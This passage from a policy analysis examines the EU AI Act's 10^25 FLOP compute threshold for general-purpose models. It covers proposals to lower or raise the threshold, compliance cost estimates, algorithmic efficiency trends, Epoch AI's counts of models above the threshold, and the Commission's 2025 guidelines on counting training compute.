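Hooker and Cohere also worried that a focus on future dangers would draw attention away from models already in use. Hooker noted that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more of their training data, and that both problems appear far below 10^25 FLOP. Cohere wrote that existing models were unlikely to meet the current thresholds, which was probably right for 10^26 but wrong for 10^25. Heim and Koessler reply that most rules for AI should not depend on compute at all. Copyright and privacy need duties that cover every general-purpose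 model, and discrimination in hiring needs rules on that use of AI. The EU Act roughly follows this structure, although its duties for ordinary models are light.

It is debatable how well the Act fits the idea of a first filter. Heim and Koessler thought it mostly did, but noted that it also requires every provider in the upper tier to mitigate systemic risks and secure its model. They hoped the codes of practice would vary these duties with test results. They also relied on the provider's right to show that its model poses no systemic risk. The Commission's 2025 guidelines made that right hard to use, so a model that crosses the threshold is less likely to leave the tier after an examination than they had expected.

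*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) offers a narrower defence. It distinguishes rules that restrict what a company may do with a model from process rules, such as a duty to register it. Restrictions require governments to weigh costs and benefits carefully. Registration costs little even if a model turns out to be harmless, and a compute threshold may be the only workable test until governments can evaluate models well. This defence easily covers the EU's notification duty but applies less well to the more expensive duties in the upper tier.

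### The case for 10^24

In a statement published two days after the deal, Philipp Hacker called the 10^25 threshold "too high", though he did not object to using compute as a criterion. He asked the Commission to lower the threshold to 10^24 by delegated act, so that it would cover GPT-3.5, Claude and Bard. He argued that models of that size already posed safety and cybersecurity risks that companies should not be left to handle alone. Part of his concern was that providers of models below the threshold had no duty to red-team them or protect them against attack. He called these providers' obligations "toothless".

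He supported this with the law and economics argument that the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply should do so. If a model has a flaw, its developer can fix it once, whereas a thousand companies that build on the model would each have to deal with it. The argument is a good reason to put duties on model developers, but it does not favour any particular threshold, because it applies equally to a large model and to a small one that many companies use.

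Hacker was stricter still about open models, recommending a ban on their open release at around 10^23 FLOP because users can remove a model's safety features once they have downloaded it. Llama 2 70B, which was already public, had been trained with about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, well above that level.

Bas, writing for Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (RCG), had proposed 10^24 as an initial threshold in October 2023. Only seven existing models exceeded it, according to data from the research group Epoch. Bas thought these models might be risky enough to deserve special attention, and that a lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover less important models.

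In December 2023, The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted strict rules, counted ten private-sector models above 10^24 in its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis*. That was slightly more than seven, but both numbers were manageable. Two of the ten were above 10^25, one from OpenAI and one, still to be confirmed, from the American start-up Inflection. None of the listed providers was European. The analysis also reported that people were debating thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26, so 10^24 was well within the range.

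Heim and Koessler replied that a threshold below the level of the leading models adds a margin of safety, but would require companies to test models that may later prove harmless and officials to check the results. They described this approach as very cautious but did not rule it out.

The Act's own wording is a bigger problem for Hacker's argument. It ties the upper tier to the most advanced models, and by December 2023 GPT-3.5 clearly did not match GPT-4. Article 51(3) lets the Commission amend the threshold so that it reflects the state of the art. Lowering it to 10^24 to include models behind the state of the art would have been hard to justify under that provision, even if Hacker was right about the risks. In March 2024, Clark made the opposite complaint, that 10^25 would soon cover too many companies.

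### What compliance would have cost

Hacker replied to worries about innovation that even at 10^24 FLOP, compliance would add only about 1 per cent to development costs. He took this figure from a study by The Future Society. The study used the duties in Parliament's Article 28b, the strictest version then under consideration, and estimated what each model would need to spend on internal evaluation, outside evaluation, and documentation with quality management. The totals in the table are the sums of those estimates.

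| Training compute | Investment per model | Compliance cost | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | €60.7 million | about €824,000 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | €234.5 million | about €981,000 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | €1,992.5 million | about €1.41 million | 0.07% |

The share falls because a hundredfold increase in compute raises the investment about 33 times and the compliance cost by less than double.

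The study's assumptions about compliance costs were fairly cautious. At 10^24 FLOP, it assumed that five extra employees would spend three months on internal evaluation at San Francisco salaries, and it allowed for a model failing its first outside evaluation. For other costs, however, it assumed that every developer would buy its chips and spend €41.4 million a year on staff, a figure derived from half of OpenAI's staff costs in 2022. Staff costs make up about two-thirds of the €60.7 million.

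A small company with the same hardware but a staff bill of €5 million would have had a compliance share of about 3.3 per cent. If it had rented its chips at the price Heim and Koessler assumed, the training run would have cost around $700,000, less than the compliance work, and the share would have risen to roughly 13 per cent. The Future Society preferred to count the cost of buying chips because cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters. But a well-funded start-up could probably have rented 1,000 H100 chips in 2024, which can perform 10^24 operations in about a month at 40 per cent of their full 16-bit speed.

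The study described its calculations as back-of-the-envelope. They make it plausible that well-funded companies such as Mistral and Aleph Alpha could have afforded the duties at a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, but they do not show that the cost would have been about 1 per cent for everyone.

### How quickly the number ages

The European AI Forum warned in October 2023 that a specific figure would need constant updating. Supporters of compute-based rules largely agreed. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) acknowledged that progress in hardware and software would erode many such rules over time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still describes better algorithms as the most widely discussed structural threat to compute-based rules.

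Suppose that a certain capability required 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and that the compute needed for it falls threefold every year. After three years, in 2026, it requires:

10^25 ÷ 3^3 = 10^25 ÷ 27 ≈ 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP

A developer could then reproduce the capability with less than 4 per cent of the compute that triggers the Act's presumption. At the same chip prices, Heim and Koessler's figure of $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run would fall to about $260,000. They also report that compute per dollar doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, the cost would fall from about $260,000 in 2024 to roughly $130,000 in 2026.

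By the same calculation, Hacker's lower threshold would have gained about 2.1 years, the time it takes the compute requirement to fall from 10^25 to 10^24 FLOP if it falls threefold each year. A model as capable as those at the threshold in December 2023 would therefore have needed less than 10^24 FLOP to train by early 2026.

A threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency is a round number near the middle of the evidence. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months, or falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year. Its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so over three years the compute needed could fall by a factor of anywhere from about 6 to about 250.

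| Halving time | Reduction over three years | Compute needed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 14.3 months | 5.7 times | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 8.4 months | 19.5 times | 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 4.5 months | 256 times | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the compute needed for the capability falls well below 10^25 FLOP. But the calculation assumes that past progress continues at a steady pace, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt that. It attributes 72 per cent of the measured gains at 2023 levels of compute (on a logarithmic scale) to one change, the move from an older type of neural network to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and training data. Both changes happened before the Act's threshold existed, and the next large one may come earlier or later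 than a steady pace implies. The study also found much smaller gains for small models, so a developer with little compute may benefit less than average.

DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check of the threefold rule. It was released in December 2024 and took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is what the rule predicts for that month. In the benchmark exercise by Hobbhahn and colleagues, it beat GPT-4o, a later and stronger model than the original GPT-4. One model cannot establish a trend, but at least among the leading models, progress had not slowed below the assumed rate.

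### Which way to move it

The usual reply is that the Commission can change the figure. This answers the objection that the Act is stuck with 10^25 well, but it doesn't settle whether the figure should be raised or lowered. Bas had already described pressure to lower it, as better algorithms allow smaller training runs to produce dangerous capabilities, and pressure to raise it, as people learn to understand and manage existing models.

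A threshold meant to keep covering models with 2023-level capabilities has to fall as those capabilities require less compute, to about 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP by 2026 in the example. One meant to cover only the leading models has to rise as their training runs grow. Heim and Koessler put that growth at about fourfold a year, which would raise the threshold from 10^25 to 6.4 × 10^26 FLOP over the same three years, more than 1,700 times the lower figure.

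Heim and Koessler read the Act as aiming at the leading models at any given time, because its definition of high-impact capabilities sets no fixed date for the comparison. On this view, the threshold should generally rise. The European Commission's questions and answers support this reading, describing the tier as covering the most advanced models "at that point in time" and saying that society may adapt to increasingly capable ones. The Act may therefore not have been meant to keep covering every model as powerful as GPT-4, as some critics expect. The "moving target problem" that Hacker and colleagues described is still a fair objection.

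Falling training costs also make the threshold hard to adjust. Better algorithms let more start-ups and universities train powerful models. If the regulator lowers the threshold to keep covering models of the same capability, it will have to supervise many more developers. If it raises the threshold to spare them, it will miss models it once thought worth examining. The number of models above the threshold will grow even if the threshold stays the same. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projected 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028.

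Hooker proposed replacing the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts to a percentile of the models released each year, combined with an index of several measures. A percentile would not go out of date, but minor releases could expand the tier. If the top 5 per cent of 1,000 models are in the tier, it contains 50. If small developers then release another 1,000 minor models, it doubles to 100, although nothing has changed at the top. Companies would also find it hard to know in advance whether a planned model would qualify, since that depends on what others release. Heim and Koessler mention the possibility of setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run. Provided that the leading company discloses its compute, minor releases would not expand the tier, and companies could more easily predict whether a model would qualify.

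Another option is effective compute, which adjusts the operation count for gains from better algorithms. In the example, a run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP in 2026 would count as 10^25 in 2023 terms. This would keep the threshold tied to a level of performance, but regulators would first have to agree on how to measure it. Heim and Koessler advised against using effective compute in law for now.

### Capability that the count misses

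Developers can improve a model without a matching increase in training compute. They can fine-tune an existing model or train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. They can also let a finished model do more computation when it answers, such as by reasoning at length or producing several answers and choosing the best. Google mentioned distillation in 2023, and Hooker made this later computation one of her main objections. Cohere warned that companies might design their training around the threshold instead of dealing with the risks.

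Heim and Koessler reply that compute is unusually hard to game. A company can understate its model's abilities on a test, but if it cuts training compute and changes nothing else, it gets a worse model. They regard better algorithms as ordinary progress and say regulators should respond by updating the threshold. Their argument is convincing for the main training run but weaker for distillation, where a company can benefit from computation that somebody else paid for. The Act closes part of this gap by counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data.

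Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and similar techniques can be worth a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, yet fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent to the count. They reply that regulators should choose the threshold by looking at finished products such as ChatGPT, which already include the improvements. Larger models benefit from the same techniques, so the ranking of models should change little. A regulator could also lower the threshold about tenfold to allow for future techniques. Lowering 10^25 this way would give 10^24, the figure Hacker wanted for other reasons.

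They would also count only the main training run, partly because developers fine-tune a model many times and would have to recalculate each time. The Act's broader count takes more work, but it is safer if developers shift more of their computation to later stages of training. Hooker complained that the rules for counting left too much room for interpretation. Heim and Koessler thought the details hardly mattered while training runs were growing fourfold a year. That is true for the largest models, but the details do matter for a company that plans to stop just short of the threshold.

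Computation at the time of use has become the hardest of these problems. In 2024 Heim and Koessler did not expect improvements after training to let a model skip several generations, but *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold might become as powerful as one above it if its user pays for enough computation. It presents a published result in which performance kept improving as computation rose by a factor of 10,000. However, an older model such as GPT-4 could probably make little use of 100,000 times its normal computation without much further research.

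A lower training threshold would catch some of these models but would not solve the problem, because the same model can be weak for one customer and strong for another who pays for more computation when using it. A rule that counted this computation would have to cover how people use a model as well as how its developer trained it. The provider could then no longer work out its legal position before training, and the ability to do so was one of the main reasons for choosing compute.

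## How many models have crossed 10^25, and whether the figure has moved

The number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew from about four at the end of 2023 to about 33 by mid-2025, but the threshold in Article 51(2) was still 10^25 in late 2026. The Commission can change the figure without new legislation, and France asked for an update in January 2025. So far the Commission has kept the number and explained how developers should count their compute.

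### The count since 2023

The most detailed public count comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had identified 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP by about June 2025. Its researchers checked recent releases from companies with enough chips for such a run, the top of several benchmark rankings, and the most-downloaded language models on the sharing site Hugging Face. Sorting the 33 models by the date of their announcement gives a rough history:

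| By the end of | Models | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 4 | 3 |
| July 2024 | 16 | 9 |
| December 2024 | 22 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 33 | 12 |

The four models from 2023 are GPT-4, its update GPT-4 Turbo, Google's Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2. The negotiators' belief that one or two leading models were above the threshold was therefore roughly right in December 2023, but out of date within eight months. Clark's prediction of a much larger regulated group has proved largely accurate, and his guess about Mistral Large was probably right too. Epoch AI estimates that Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, based on its known training cost and a French cloud company's prices, and that its successor, Mistral Large 2, took 2.1 × 10^25.

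OpenAI, Google and Anthropic developed 19 of the 33 models. The number of developers has grown more slowly than the number of models, which helps the AI Office, because a company can reuse much of its safety work from one model to the next.

The Office may also have fewer models to supervise than the list suggests. Some of the listed models may not be on the EU market, and Meta was still training one, Llama 4 Behemoth. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count everything a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's reasoning model o1 separately from GPT-4o. If OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which it has not confirmed, the Commission would treat the two as one model.

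The count has presumably grown a lot since June 2025. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

### How far outsiders can estimate closed models

Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision. For Llama 3.1 405B, for example, it could use the published parameter count and dataset size. Inflection reported that it trained Inflection-2 with 10^25 FLOP. Since the Act requires more than 10^25, that model may not be over the threshold.

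Epoch AI calls another 14 estimates low-precision and the remaining ten speculative. For several closed models, the researchers inferred compute from benchmark scores:

- For each benchmark, they fitted a curve relating scores to training compute, using models whose compute they knew. They left out less efficient models, because newer algorithms get better scores from the same compute.
- They read off how much compute the closed model's score would imply.
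- They took the median of the results across all the benchmarks.

When tested on models with known compute, the method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For example, it put Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B above the threshold, at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24. An error of this size would not bring GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI puts at 6.4 × 10^25, below the threshold, but it could do so for Gemini 1.5 Pro, whose estimate of 1.6 × 10^25 falls to about 7 × 10^24 when divided by 2.2.

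The method does not work for reasoning models, which do extra computation when they answer and so score higher than their training compute would suggest. Epoch AI gives no figure for o1 or o3 but includes them because OpenAI had the hardware and probably built them on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. The evidence for video models is weaker still. OpenAI's Sora is on the list mainly because it produced better results than Meta's Movie Gen, which was trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP.

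Epoch AI thinks another 22 models are below the threshold but cannot confidently rule them out. If all 22 were above it, the total would be 55. If instead all ten speculative entries were below it, the total would be 23. Outsiders can therefore tell that dozens of models had crossed 10^25 by mid-2025, but not exactly how many.

### Forecasts

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a central projection of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a range of 103 to 306. Developers announced 17 of the models on Epoch AI's list in the 11 months after July 2024. At that pace, the total would reach about 98 by the end of 2028, so reaching the lower end of the range would require almost no acceleration.

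Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) focuses on 10^26. Epoch AI estimated that xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, was the first model above that level. The report projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030. This assumes that the compute of the largest training run keeps growing 4.6-fold a year and that the number of notable models released each year grows by 18 per cent. The projection for 2030 falls to 61 if investment levels off after the computing clusters now under construction are built, and rises to 528 if investment booms and spreads across more developers.

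On the central projection, a threshold of 10^26 would cover about as many models at the start of 2027 as 10^25 covered in mid-2025. Raising the figure tenfold would thus gain roughly a year and a half. (The two counts are not fully comparable, since the projection includes only notable models and treats a base model and its later versions as one.)

### DeepSeek and other capable models below the threshold

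None of DeepSeek's models is among the 33. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about a third of 10^25 FLOP. R1, which made the company famous in January 2025, would have crossed the threshold only if turning V3 into R1 had taken another 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP. That seems very unlikely, since it is twice as much as training V3 itself took.

The figure for V3 relies on DeepSeek's own report, but a moderate understatement would not put the model over the threshold. With 37 billion active parameters, V3 would have needed about 45 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, three times as many as DeepSeek reported.

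DeepSeek's success prompted discussions within the Commission. In spring 2025, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons, for its article *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*, that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold and that DeepSeek had shown a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. He said the threshold should change over time and the Commission should add benchmarks and indicators for capability. Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would consider designating a mainstream app like DeepSeek's, whatever its compute.

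OpenAI's o3-mini was a similar case to DeepSeek. It came first in the benchmark exercise by Hobbhahn and colleagues, yet Epoch AI thinks it was probably below 10^25 FLOP because it is small.

More models now exceed 10^25 FLOP, so the threshold no longer singles out the most advanced ones. It also misses some of the most advanced models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini, which were trained with less compute. Raising the threshold would exclude the less advanced models that it now covers, but it would also miss more of the most advanced ones.

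Despite both errors, compute is still useful as a proxy, since Epoch AI can infer it from benchmark scores to within a factor of about two. But that estimate relies on comparing models of similar efficiency, and DeepSeek-V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B with less than a tenth of the compute. The proxy therefore works reasonably well among developers who use similar methods, but badly when one of them finds much better methods.

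### The power in Article 51(3)

Article 51(3) requires that the European Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds and supplement the benchmarks and indicators "when necessary, for these thresholds to reflect the state of the art". This is worded as a duty, but the Commission decides when a change is necessary. In its guidelines, the Commission describes itself only as "empowered" to make one.

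Parliament and the Council cannot amend a delegated act, but either can block it within three months, or six if they extend the period. An act adopted in December 2026 would therefore normally take effect in March 2027 at the earliest.

The power covers both changes Regnier mentioned. The Commission could raise the compute figure to remove models that have fallen behind, and add a benchmark to capture efficient ones like DeepSeek-V3. It is less clear whether a benchmark score could create its own presumption, because Article 51(2) attaches one only to compute. At the least, providers could use a benchmark to assess whether their models have high-impact capabilities. According to the guidelines, until the Commission adopts such an act, providers have to notify it of a model only because of the model's compute or because the model is a large modification of one already in the upper tier.

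### Calls for a higher figure

France wanted the Commission to update the threshold and the related criteria before the rules for models began to apply on 2 August 2025, according to a French government document reported in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* (Bertuzzi and Comte, 2025). By July, Germany was also pushing for a higher figure, and both governments wanted to ease the burden on local firms, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Both of the Mistral models on Epoch AI's list would drop below a threshold of 10^26, which helps explain France's interest.

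Industry lobbyists in Germany proposed raising the threshold to 10^26 in 2025. They argued that 10^25 covered less capable models than the law originally intended. This was true, but 10^26 would have been too high at the time. Among the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure, only Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above it. It would have excluded GPT-4.5, one of OpenAI's newest models. The case for 10^26 is stronger by late 2026, as leading training runs have presumably kept growing.

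Support for a revision extended beyond people who wanted lighter rules. Bertuzzi reports that Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for his warnings about advanced AI, also backed a revision and wanted a rebuttal mechanism as well. The Act already lets providers contest their classification, so Bengio may have had a more practical procedure in mind.

The Commission planned to brief the member states about an update on 18 September 2025. It preferred to keep the matter separate from its wider plans to simplify EU digital law. This made sense procedurally, because a delegated act doesn't require negotiating a new law.

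In a study published by the Joint Research Centre in October 2025 in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed regular reviews of the threshold and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups. Reviews at fixed intervals would suit companies better than occasional changes under political pressure, because companies plan training runs long in advance and want to know which rules will apply when a run ends.

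Others objected to using compute at all. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a 2025 paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche argued that the compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not favour one technical approach over another. They expected compute to become a poor measure of risk as developers use more distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models. They recommended that the AI Office reconsider the role of the thresholds. Amazon and Microsoft supported the project, but CERRE says they bear no responsibility for the paper's content.

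The lawyer Wouter Seinen had made a similar complaint in spring 2025, in Pinsent Masons' *EU moves to clarify AI Act scope for gen-AI*. He also asked how the Commission would audit a company's compute, and pointed out that counting FLOP would make little sense for a model trained on a quantum computer.

The neutrality objection is partly right, since the compute test favours a company that distils somebody else's model over one that trains its own. But the legal condition for the upper tier is capability, regardless of training method, and the Commission can also designate individual models. CERRE recommends more than the AI Office can deliver. The Commission can change the number in Article 51(2), but abolishing the compute presumption would probably require an amendment by Parliament and the Council.

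By April 2026 the Commission still had not committed itself to an update, Bertuzzi reported, although experts and governments had urged one.

### What counts as training compute

While the threshold stayed the same, the European Commission settled in its July 2025 guidelines how to measure a model against it. As a general rule, a provider should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes:

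- pre-training, fine-tuning and any other computation that directly updates the model's parameters;
- generating synthetic training data that is not publicly accessible, including data that the provider then discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts all 100;
- the training behind any existing weights that the provider merges into the model or uses as a starting point.

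A provider need not count:

- evaluations and red-teaming;
- research and failed experiments that improve the model only through what people learn from them;
- training a separate model that scores answers during reinforcement learning;
- training a larger "parent" model that the provider uses for distillation.

The last exclusion matters most for capable models below the threshold. A company could spend 10^26 FLOP on a large model and distil it into a small one. The small model's total would include its own training run and the compute used to generate any private training data, but none of the 10^26. The large model would still be in the upper tier if the company placed it on the EU market. If the company kept it as a research tool and sold only the small model, the compute test might cover neither model.

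Providers can calculate total training compute from the number of chips, the running time and the speed actually achieved, or with the usual formula if it fits the model's design. Operations on 8-bit and 16-bit numbers count equally.

The Commission accepts an error of up to 30 per cent of the reported estimate. A provider that estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. The provider must keep monitoring its compute during training and afterwards, and notify the Commission if the total reaches the threshold.

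### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the original was in the upper tier, the new model is too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the full set of duties.

Suppose a company adapts Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. The limit is:

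3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.27 × 10^25 FLOP

By the usual formula, the company would have to train the model on more than 5.2 trillion additional tokens to exceed this limit. Fine-tuning it on 50 billion tokens, a large amount for most businesses, would take about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1 per cent of the limit.

If the company does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it, the limit for a model in the upper tier becomes a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For a closed model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, this fallback is ten times stricter than the normal rule, so the company has a good reason to ask the original provider how much compute it used.

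If the company instead starts from DeepSeek-V3, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, it becomes the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model once it adds more than 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. A provider also has to count the training behind the weights it starts from, so the modified model would pass 10^25 and enter the upper tier once the company had added about 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP in total.

According to Pinsent Masons, the AI Office's spring 2025 draft instead used fixed limits of a third of 10^22 FLOP for ordinary models and a third of 10^25 FLOP for the upper tier. The Commission made the limit relative because training a larger model on the same amount of new data takes more compute. A relative limit is fairer to companies that adapt large models. At the time, the Office knew of no modification that would have put the company that made it in the upper tier, and the Commission described the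 final rule as mainly forward-looking.

### The omnibus and the start of enforcement

The AI omnibus, the first substantive amendment to the Act, left the figure unchanged. In April 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) listed topics on which the presidency wanted more room to negotiate. The list included the division of work between the AI Office and national authorities, but not the compute threshold. The final regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed many of the rules for high-risk systems but kept the original timetable for general-purpose models, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

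The European Commission's consolidated text of the Act as of that date still gives 10^25 in Article 51(2) and shows no amendment to the article. As of early December 2026, there was no public report of a delegated act changing the figure or adding a benchmark.

The consequences of crossing the threshold changed in August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and a provider that crosses 10^25 without notifying the Commission now risks one. The power to demand information also partly answers Seinen's question about audits, though the Commission still depends on the records that companies keep.

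Providers of many of the models on Epoch AI's list have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Under the European Commission's guidelines, that deadline applies to any model that was on the EU market before 2 August 2025, and developers had announced all 33 models on the list before then. The extension covers a model's entire lifecycle, so it may also apply to an update released in 2026 if the provider built it on the same pre-training run. For now, fines are mainly a risk for providers of models that entered the EU market after Epoch AI counted the 33.
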